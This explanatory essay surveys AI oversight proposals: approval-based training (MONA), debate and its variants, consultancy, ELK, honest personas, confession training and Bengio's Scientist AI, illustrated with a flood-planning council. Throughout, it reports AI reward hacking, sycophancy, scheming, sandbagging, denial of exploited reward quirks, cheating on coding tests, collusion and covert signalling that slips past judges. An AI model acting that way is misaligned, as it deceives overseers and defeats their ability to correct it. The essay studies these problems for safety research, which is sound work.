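How the overseer decided on approval mattered. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each case, and the approval for a summary depended on how the copy's decision scored. With this change, the hidden signal about nationality came back. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that overseers should rate whether a step seems good to them and ignore its outcome. Christiano's essay is less strict, since it lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the aids the imagined Hugh may use.

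### What MONA costs

In the loan experiment, the MONA model scored no higher than 0.4, which the researchers welcomed because higher scores came from discrimination. The same restriction would block good strategies that no overseer understands. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move badly, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it.

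MONA doesn't limit the AI to its overseer's level, though. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each next position, the trained AI does at least as well as the expert. Developers can also credit an action for rewards over a few steps instead of one. On the grid, a somewhat longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but too long a horizon brought the hacking back.

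Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and fix most reward hacks.

MONA's main limit for an AI that writes options is that a page of options is a single step. MONA removes the AI's incentive to word the page to set up a reward next month, but the AI can still gain by flattering the mayor today. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix sycophancy, and they would combine it with methods that help the overseer judge each step.

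### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposes splitting the work among several systems. In what he calls an *open agency*, some models write a variety of plans for a stated goal, and others compare and criticise them. People use the criticism to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors report on progress and people revise the plan.

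For the flood, three models might each write several plans, a fourth estimate the costs, and a fifth look for harm to towns downstream. The council would pick a plan, and a system that had no part in writing it would carry it out, with enough money for one season of payments to farmers. Drexler compares this to planning a trip with software that suggests itineraries, waits for the traveller to pick one and then makes the bookings.

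He places few limits on how capable the systems may be, because the model describes roles, and the same very capable AI could fill all of them. The safety comes from how the roles are arranged. Plans have to be written out for other systems to use, so people can read them too. Most plans get thrown away anyway, and a badly explained one is a good candidate for rejection.

Opponents reply that the systems might collude against the people they serve or share the same blind spots. It is hard to get varied plans from similar models, and the raters in Shi and colleagues' study chose badly among one AI's candidates. Supporters think collusion among the systems would be fragile. Developers could make it harder by training the AI critics separately and rewarding them for finding faults, although this helps only to the extent that the critics are good at finding them.

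### Leike's proposal

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, applied a similar pattern to alignment research itself. He proposed building an AI just trustworthy enough to speed up the research, instead of trying to solve the whole problem first. People would evaluate the AI's ideas and use the good ones to align more capable systems. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million.

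The plan relies on Leike's view that evaluating an idea is often easier than having one. It requires little else of the AI, which needs no access to the open internet and doesn't have to tell people everything it knows about a topic, as long as some of what it tells them helps. A research assistant that keeps half its ideas to itself is still useful. Omissions can do more harm when an AI advises a council, which may build the wrong defences if it never hears about buy-outs.

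Leike also argues that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they can't safely adopt one from a human researcher either. That is true, but an AI could produce a million drafts for someone to pick the most impressive from, which human researchers don't do. Armstrong's argument about siren worlds applies directly to a search that wide.

Leike himself doesn't expect unaided human judgement to be enough. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that as AI systems get smarter, people will no longer be able to evaluate what the systems are doing and will need new techniques to control them. He also acknowledges that an AI able to do alignment research might further speed up the development of more powerful AI.

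### What the veto gives people

Under all these designs, a bad proposal does no damage until somebody approves it. The council can reject every proposal and lose only time, though the delay can be serious when the river is rising.

The council can also ask the AI for its reasons. Farquhar and colleagues allow the AI to explain a step before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. An AI that learns from ratings will learn to write persuasive explanations, whether or not they are true.

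Small steps are useful when the city can reverse them. It can pay ten farmers for one season, see how that affects the water, and stop if the results are poor. Demolishing houses can't be tried out this way, because even ten demolitions can't be undone.

### Harm that no single step contains

A series of sensible approvals can still end badly. Suppose a city council approves an AI's proposals to put sensors in the drains, then to install pumps that the AI switches on and off, and then to save money by dismissing the crew who worked the valves by hand. The city then can't drain its streets without the AI, although nobody proposed making it dependent on the AI.

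MONA is partly a reply to this objection. If training doesn't reward an AI's step for its later results, that training gives the AI no reason to plan the sequence. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they still can't guarantee safety, because the first step of a hack may happen to look good by itself, and other training may have given the AI aims of its own. They consider hacks that an AI stumbles on far less dangerous than hacks that training searches for.

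This deals with scheming but not with drift. Even a perfectly honest AI and a thrifty council could reach the same result. To prevent that, the council has to look at more than one step at a time, for instance by voting on the whole drainage plan before its parts. The engineer could also ask at every review what the city will no longer be able to do for itself afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate. With smaller steps, the overseer sees too little of the plan, and larger ones give the AI more room to hide a fault.

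### Tired reviewers

If an AI takes 600 actions a day and each needs two minutes of review, people have 20 hours of reviewing to do every day. Reviewers with that load will hurry, and a reviewer who has just approved 199 harmless actions has little reason to expect trouble from the next. People defer to an AI even when they aren't tired, as many did in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues.

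Christiano's design avoids most of the work of approving each step, because Arthur, the AI, predicts Hugh's ratings and Hugh rarely has to give them himself. When the stakes are high, Arthur should sometimes consult Hugh even if it already knows what he will say. An AI that does this will also consult him when it is wrong about what he wants. With MONA, people approve steps during training, before anyone is waiting for a decision, so they can take their time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could set up a prediction market or a research project to rate a step.

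A model trained to predict tired people's ratings will learn to predict their mistakes too. Christiano expects this to produce careless work that Hugh soon notices. He may be right if the AI only imitates what Hugh tends to approve. But if training pushes hard towards high ratings, the AI will find whatever a tired reviewer lets through, because optimisation pressure amplifies the biases in ratings, as Shapira and colleagues proved.

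The council could instead review a random sample of actions with full attention. Suppose it checks 5% of actions and recognises every fault in the ones it checks. If there are 50 bad actions, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one, but if there is only one, the chance is 5%. Sampling works for faults that recur and do little damage each time. Steps that the city can't undo, such as demolishing houses, need a careful review every time.

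## The view that an opponent should attack each proposal before anyone judges it

A reviewer who approves each step has to find every fault alone, and a tired reviewer misses some. Supporters of *debate* would have a second AI look for faults and reward it for finding them. The judge then only has to decide which AI made the better case.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a training game for two AIs, which can be copies of the same model:

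1. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes each AI better at winning.

Suppose two AIs debate before a judge where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI sees no way to change the judge's mind again. Each AI uses its turns to make the point most likely to win, so the judge doesn't hear about beaches or Alaskan summers.

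Irving and colleagues expect the honest side to win because they think lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make every statement fit the facts, while its opponent needs to expose only one that doesn't. If they are right, an AI facing an equally able opponent does best by telling the truth persuasively. They say only experiments can show whether this holds for human judges, and their small experiment used an image classifier as the judge.

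Irving and colleagues think that rewarding both AIs for seeming honest would be worse than training them to persuade, even though training an AI to persuade can sound like training it to deceive. Two AIs rewarded for seeming honest could tell the same lie and share the reward.

Once the AI has been trained to open with the answer it can best defend, people can use that answer without running a debate each time. The council would then see a proposal without any objections, and would be relying on the debates from training.

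### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues support their hopes with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computing they take. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can work out quickly. If one AI proposes answers, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. If two AIs debate, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponentially many steps.

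Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose an AI says there are 78,498 primes below a million. The judge can't count them, so the AI also has to say how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is wrong, and the opponent says which. The AI then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and check whether one number is prime.

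The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The opponent needs that computing power because it can't tell which half is wrong without doing its own count. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list ways people could fall short of the ideal judge. For instance, people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a council that already favors levees may dismiss a good case against one.

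### When nobody supplies the answers

Researchers often assign the two AIs opposite answers to defend. A council that asks what its options are has no such pair of answers to assign, so somebody has to decide what the AIs will argue about. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, each AI picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. An AI may even answer that nobody can tell which flood measure is best, but it has to defend that answer too, because otherwise both AIs would give it every time.

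The opponent can object to a proposal or offer a rival. An objection alone is hard to weigh. Every flood measure has drawbacks, so the council can't decide whether to build the levee just from a true complaint about it. If the opponent offers a rival, the judge can compare the two proposals, which is often easier than judging one alone. If the judge can correctly rank any two holidays, an AI that goes first can win only by naming the best one, since its opponent would otherwise name a better one.

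Suppose the city's AI proposes raising the levee by a metre. Its opponent proposes instead paying the upstream farmers to let 216 hectares of fields flood, which would hold the 1,080,000 cubic metres that the channel can't carry. The first AI accepts that figure but replies that the rising river will fill the fields before the peak arrives. This is the fault the engineer overlooked earlier, when she split the question into parts. The opponent answers that a bank 4.2 metres high separates the fields from the river, and that the farmers can open a sluice in it just before the peak. The first AI says that the river will top the bank six hours before the peak. The engineer finds in the records that the water stood at 3.9 metres six hours before the peak of the last comparable flood, and she rules for the opponent.

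She settled the debate by comparing two numbers, and she didn't have to think to ask about timing. But she has learned only that the fields beat the levee. Buying out the riverside houses might beat both, and neither AI mentioned it. The first AI couldn't switch to buy-outs halfway through, because an AI that changes its answer loses. We can expect buy-outs to come up only through training over many debates, because an AI that opens with the second-best plan will keep losing to opponents that propose a better one.

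### What an opponent can expose

Debate is well suited to exposing omissions, because the opponent is a copy of the same model, so it knows what the first AI left out and can win by mentioning it. If the first AI hides its estimate that a basin's upkeep will cost twice the budget, the opponent has a reason to reveal that estimate. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each AI read the other's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

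However, two copies of a model also tend to overlook the same options. If the model has no information about buy-outs, its copies will probably never raise them. The opponent also has no reason to mention an option that the judge doesn't want to hear about. If council members mark down any AI that talks of demolishing homes, an AI that proposes buy-outs will lose debates, and both AIs will learn to leave them out, as a single AI trained on approval would.

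When the proposal is a list of options, the opponent can always name something that isn't on it, such as moving the whole city. The council therefore needs a rule that a missing option counts only if it might have changed the decision.

For long proposals, Irving and colleagues would have each AI commit to its full answer at the start and show the judge only small parts of it. If a hundred-page flood plan contains something dangerous, the opponent can warn the judge without revealing most of the plan.

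Even when a debate ends with the right answer, the AIs have some freedom in how they argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate. An AI with another aim can choose which set to use and how to frame and order the statements. In the flood debate, an AI that favours movable gates could defend the right plan using only examples of gates working well.

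Holland and colleagues analyse a form of debate in which one AI reports probabilities and loses only if an error exceeds a set tolerance. The AI can shade every report by less than that to convey information about something unrelated. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by having the opponent also look for errors that persist over several rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

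### Open consultancy

A simpler design has no second AI. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer, and a judge who knows less decides how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, since it may seem reckless to let an AI that could have aims of its own choose what to argue for. In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes letting the AI choose. It picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability the judge gives that the answer is right. After training, people accept whichever answer the AI picks.

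Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. Let c_c be how far the AI's best case for the right answer convinces the judge, and c_i how far its best case for the wrong answer does. An AI trained to convince picks the right answer exactly when

c_c > c_i

If the best case for the basin would leave the judge 70% sure and the best case for the levee 60% sure, the AI argues for the basin, even if it would prefer to see the levee built. When the wrong answer is more convincing, the open consultant picks it every time, while an AI assigned an answer at random can still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

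He also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate because the judge is noisy. Suppose that arguments for right answers score 52 out of 100 on average and arguments for wrong answers score 50, but individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20. If a debate puts one argument of each kind before the judge, the right one scores higher only about 53% of the time. The open consultant can't foresee how any particular argument will score, so it gets the highest average score by always arguing for the right answer.

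The consultant does better because training averages out the noise, which a single debate can't do. With about 800 scores of each kind, a gap of 2 points would be twice its standard error.

Roger calls some of his assumptions unrealistic. He assumes that right answers are more convincing on average, that the noise in the two scores is independent, and that the AI can't predict that noise. An AI that learned which graphs impress a judge could use them to make wrong answers convincing. He also assumes that seeing both arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing the judge finds either one, which removes the main reason for holding a debate.

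Open consultancy has another advantage, which doesn't depend on noise. If a question requires a long calculation, an AI with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result would support the other side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for the result.

### Does the comparison with debate hold up?

A commenter on Roger's post objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. The commenter could write plausible cases both for and against √3 being a rational number, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate the judge has to choose between them, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. In consultancy, where the judge sees only one case, both might score 90%, with no guarantee that the correct one scores higher. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work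 less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because the way arguments interact often matters. He was unsure on which tasks this would start to matter.

Another commenter, who had worked on experiments with both methods, replied that real debate training would let the model choose its answer too. The reward for winning would also train that choice, so the model would learn to pick the answer most likely to win and defend it against the next most likely. The experiments assigned answers at random only so that both methods would start from 50% and the researchers could measure what each added. The fair comparison is therefore between open consultancy and *open debate*, in which the AI picks its answer but still faces an opponent. Roger accepted that debate used this way has the same benefit.

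Roger's two-answer condition leaves out a problem that both open designs raise for a council. An AI that may write any page will pick the most convincing one it can find, so the right answer has to be more convincing than every wrong answer the AI can think of. This becomes harder as the AI searches more widely, as in Armstrong's argument about siren worlds. Roger notes that open consultancy closely resembles ordinary RLHF, which can amplify flattery. In open debate, the opponent can at least tell the judge what is wrong with the page.

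Neither design works on an AI that deliberately avoids good arguments throughout training, because training can only reinforce what the AI tries. Roger adds that both are too slow if a few bad answers can cause a catastrophe, since training corrects an AI only after it has given them.

### Faults that nobody can find

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with people as judges and debaters, and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution.

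One example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest AI claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. It then has to guess again among ten smaller ranges, and so on for about 300 rounds. It will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will declare the dishonest AI the winner. A real judge could run the quick test too, but many practical questions have no such test.

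A flood plan can have the same structure. Suppose an AI argues that a levee will hold because each of its ten sections will hold, that each section will hold because each of its ten parts will, and so on through six levels, to a million details. The opponent's model of the whole river shows that the levee will fail, but not where. If the opponent picks a detail at random, its chance of finding the fault is one in a million.

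One solution is to make the AI write out its entire argument, with every step in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates of this kind that an honest AI can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

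### Asking the opponent for odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the AI split its argument but no longer ask the opponent to locate the fault. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each of them is to be true. The prover picks a claim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that the judge can decide. In the last round, the prover's reward is

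a · (t − p)

where p is the estimate, t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high. In earlier rounds, the estimator's next set of estimates takes the place of the judge's decision, so the estimator can lose points by contradicting itself.

Suppose that exactly one of the levee's ten sections will fail, and that neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each section a 90% chance of holding and the whole levee a 0% chance. If the prover picks a section and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the section holds and loses 0.9 in the other. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover also gets an initial reward that depends on how likely the estimator thinks its answer is, but that reward is zero here too, so the prover gains nothing on average by hiding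 the fault.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If all ten sections are sound, a dishonest estimator can still insist that one will fail while being off by only 0.1 on each section. So the method needs *stable* arguments, in which small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ · ε of changing, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For a levee that needs all ten sections, ρ is 10. If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, ρ is only about 4 for the claim that most do, even with hundreds of studies.

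Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, and the right answers to all its parts, is guaranteed a minimum average reward whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, using comparable computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to about that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore can't expect to gain by lying, even with an unstable argument. However, the method rejects some true claims, such as those that rest on a mathematical proof that fails if any one line is wrong.

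These guarantees have limits. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 32,768 for five parts and over a billion for ten. The guarantee against lying holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. Guan and Hou (2026) found in *When Debate Fails* that training small models with this method did not produce truthful reasoning.

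### Rejecting arguments that depend on one detail

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same kind of question with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. One AI splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent wins at once if it can show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how the argument fits together, and the debate continues there. The opponent never needs to know which part is false.

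Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and the AI says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the AI is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and checking one of those 66 at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the AI says that only 50 papers support the claim, it loses the debate because its argument is too fragile. A single error could overturn the argument, and a random check might find that error only one time in 50.

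Li and colleagues prove that an honest AI always wins if it has a stable argument and can answer every part correctly. An AI that gives a wrong answer has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates would have at least a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer. If each split produces 99 parts, checking every detail would take 99³ = 970,299 checks. These guarantees hold for each question separately, and honest play is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator has to adapt to the prover it faces.

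They also prove that no method can do much better if it can ask the judge for verdicts but can't see how the judge reaches them. Any such method needs a number of verdicts roughly proportional to ρᵈ. That is about a million for the levee with six levels of ten parts, so these rules let the judge reject the argument but don't make it easy to check.

An AI that claims its list of options is complete faces the same difficulty, because leaving out one good option makes the claim false. It can't prove the list is complete by ruling out the alternatives one by one, since that argument would be as fragile as the one about the levee. To show that the list is incomplete, the opponent still has to know of a missing option and name it, as in the original game.

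### Checking a single adviser

A council with only one AI can attack the AI's proposals itself. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single AI adviser. They build on the *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover. The person chooses details to check, and each check the claim passes adds evidence for it. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or the allowed number of checks runs out first.

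Zhang and colleagues prove that if the person has a reliable bound on how often each check lets a false claim through, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the AI does. If the budget allows enough checks to reach the threshold, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of each round's chance that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

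Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and a true one passes 98% of the time. With five checks, the person accepts a false claim at most about 3% of the time and a true one about 90% of the time. With twenty, the chance of accepting a false claim falls to at most about one in a million, but the person accepts only 67% of true ones. A longer review therefore helps the council reject bad proposals, but it also leads the council to reject more good ones.

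It is hard to know how often a check lets a false claim through. In one of their examples, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If she checks one of its J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. An engineer could check the gauge readings in a flood plan the same way, because she has a complete list of them. Nobody has such a list of the plans that the AI left out. The claim under review also has to be definitely true or false, and it stays the same throughout. The engineer can therefore test the AI's figures for the basin, but those checks won't show her that buy-outs would have been better.

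## The view that the proposer itself must be made trustworthy

Approval, debate and spot checks all depend on a judge who, given enough help, can recognise a good answer. Some researchers doubt that any judge can do this on the hardest tasks. They would instead change the AI that writes the proposals so that it reports what it knows, even when nobody could tell if it didn't.

### How a safety assessment can be wrong without a lie

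Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set out this case in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They examine a plan much like Leike's, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to study whether the next generation is safe. This work produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing an aim of their own. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no agent is sabotaging the research, the assessment could still look sound and be badly wrong.

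The argument starts from *hard-to-check tasks*, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they have to rely on honesty tests or experiments with weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful one. Experts can make such judgements badly. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that an "aether" carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not be corrected in time, because their mistake could be exposed by the deployment of a dangerous AI. The aether example shows that a whole field can be wrong together, but it is an inference that alignment researchers are wrong in the same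 way, since nobody has the right answers to compare their judgements with.

Training on approval then concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 coding slips, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 overstated conclusions, of which they catch 10. The approved work contains 10 slips and 90 overstatements, and training on it makes overstatement even more common. This step has the best support, because Shapira and colleagues proved that such training amplifies a bias in the ratings. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, but testers should worry more about the errors they can't count.

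AI errors may also differ from human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tips off the AI under test. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues support this claim with examples but do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors.

Shared errors do the most damage when researchers combine their results. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and their papers may rest on the same assumption. Suppose developers begin by thinking it equally likely that a new AI is or isn't scheming, and it then passes ten tests. An AI that isn't scheming always passes, while a schemer passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that this AI is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now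 suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on one false assumption, in which case any schemer would pass them all. The chance that a schemer passes all ten becomes

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that this AI is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the earlier figure, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely lower it. Every one of the ten papers could report its own result correctly. The arithmetic is certain, but Bowkis and colleagues only argue, and do not show, that AI agents' errors are more correlated than human researchers' errors.

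Developers could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on what the agent left out. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, doubt that debate solves the problem either, because some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgements and no existing method is good at recombining probabilities that depend on one another. They conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-check tasks reliably the first time.

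### The diamond in the vault

A trustworthy proposer would have to report what it knows, even where people would believe something else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, makes this problem precise with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI looks for actions that will result in the owner seeing the diamond in its place. It could lock out a thief, or it could let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner would see the same image either way, although the predictor's calculations distinguish the two cases.

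The owner wants to add a *reporter*, a part of the AI that uses the predictor's information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two different reporters would score perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's information implies, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases people either can't label the answer or label it wrongly, and wrong labels reward the human simulator.

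The council has the same problem when it asks an AI whether a flood plan has a hidden flaw. A direct translator would mention the flaw, while a human simulator would say whatever the city's engineer would conclude from reading the plan. To tell which one they have, testers need a case where they know something that a person reading the answer could not work out.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Split Personality Training*. They used a copy of a language model that its makers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. One such quirk was a supposed preference for answers that give countries' populations in brackets. Dietz and colleagues added an "honest persona", a small set of extra weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. The persona reviews the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. It shares the rest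 of the model's weights, so it can draw on what the model has learned.

| Reviewer | Caught answers that used a quirk | Cleared clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary model that never learned the quirks | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model could use only visible clues, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% suggests that the persona used knowledge inside the trained model. Some of the gap may come from the persona's practice at reviewing, which the ordinary model lacked. The written reviews are better evidence because they often named the exact quirk, even though none of the persona's training examples contained any of the quirks.

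Half the answers in the test used a quirk. If only 1 answer in 100 did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 97 correct alarms and 465 false ones in 10,000 answers, so about five in six alarms would be false. Each version of the persona also came from a single training run.

Dietz and colleagues recognise that a persona could become a human simulator. The persona learned from reviews written by another AI, and if that AI had seen only the answers, the easiest thing for the persona to learn would have been to imitate an outside reviewer. They therefore showed the reviewing AI the model's answers under neutral instructions and under instructions that encouraged a fault, and told it which were which. They concede that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable. Success in revealing planted secrets also doesn't establish whether a persona would reveal something the model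 had learned without anybody planting it.

### Paying a model to confess

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has trained models to report their own faults. After answering, the model writes a *confession*, in which it lists what a good answer should have done, says whether its answer did each of those things, and notes any doubts and judgement calls. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps the reward for its answer and can earn another by admitting it.

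The judge of confessions can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues expect the truth to be the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Training on the tests then favours the trick. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the judge of confessions half the time. An honest confession can point to the line of code that does the cheating, which should convince the judge more often than that. Training favours honesty whenever

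P(judge accepts a true confession) > P(judge accepts a false one)

To test this, the researchers used a judge that was bad at counting. They asked the model for texts with set sentence lengths, such as 12 words, then 18, then 12. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing wrong lengths during training. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Anyone can check the sentence lengths with a word counter, so this is a fair test of whether confessions can be more reliable than their judge.

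Results on other kinds of misbehaviour were mixed. Training generally made the model more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. But it seemed to make confessions worse in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model reads that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. A council would also want to know the motive, because it separates an honest mistake from a hidden aim.

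Confessions are weakest on omissions. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly to questions people ask but not to ones they did not know to ask. The council can ask which options the AI left out. If the AI answers "buy-outs", the judge can see that they are missing from the page, but a judge who has never thought of buy-outs has no reason to object if it answers "none". A false confession then passes as easily as a true one, so training no longer favours the truth. Models also confess less reliably when they are confused than when they misbehave on purpose, so the method does little about ignorance.

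Testers could measure this weakness by giving the AI a file that mentions buy-outs, rewarding it for leaving them off the page, and checking whether its confession names them when the judge has not seen the file.

### An AI without aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to build an AI that has no aims to hide. He founded the non-profit LawZero to develop this "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and means of acting. The Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, no goals and few means of acting.

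Its central component is a *Predictor*, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some other information. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to keep the Predictor honest. One is to change the training data. The data would record that "an engineer wrote in 2019 that the levee is sound" instead of "the levee is sound". The Predictor would then have to estimate the probability that the levee is sound from everything else it has learned. Only measurements, proofs and the like would enter the data as facts. The council could then ask whether the levee is sound, rather than what an engineer would say about it. Bengio hopes to avoid a human simulator this way.

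The other is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the Predictor's reward doesn't depend on what happens after people read its answers. Two equally accurate forecasts get the same reward, even if one frightens the council into buying flood gates and the other leaves it calm.

To vet a proposal, the system compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases the proposal, p₁, with the probability if it withholds it, p₀. It withholds the proposal when

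ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that people set. Suppose a wider river channel would raise the next town's chance of flooding from 1% to 3%. The left side is about 1.12. A limit of 0.69 lets the odds of harm double, but here they triple, so the system withholds the plan. Other AIs could submit proposals to the same check. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

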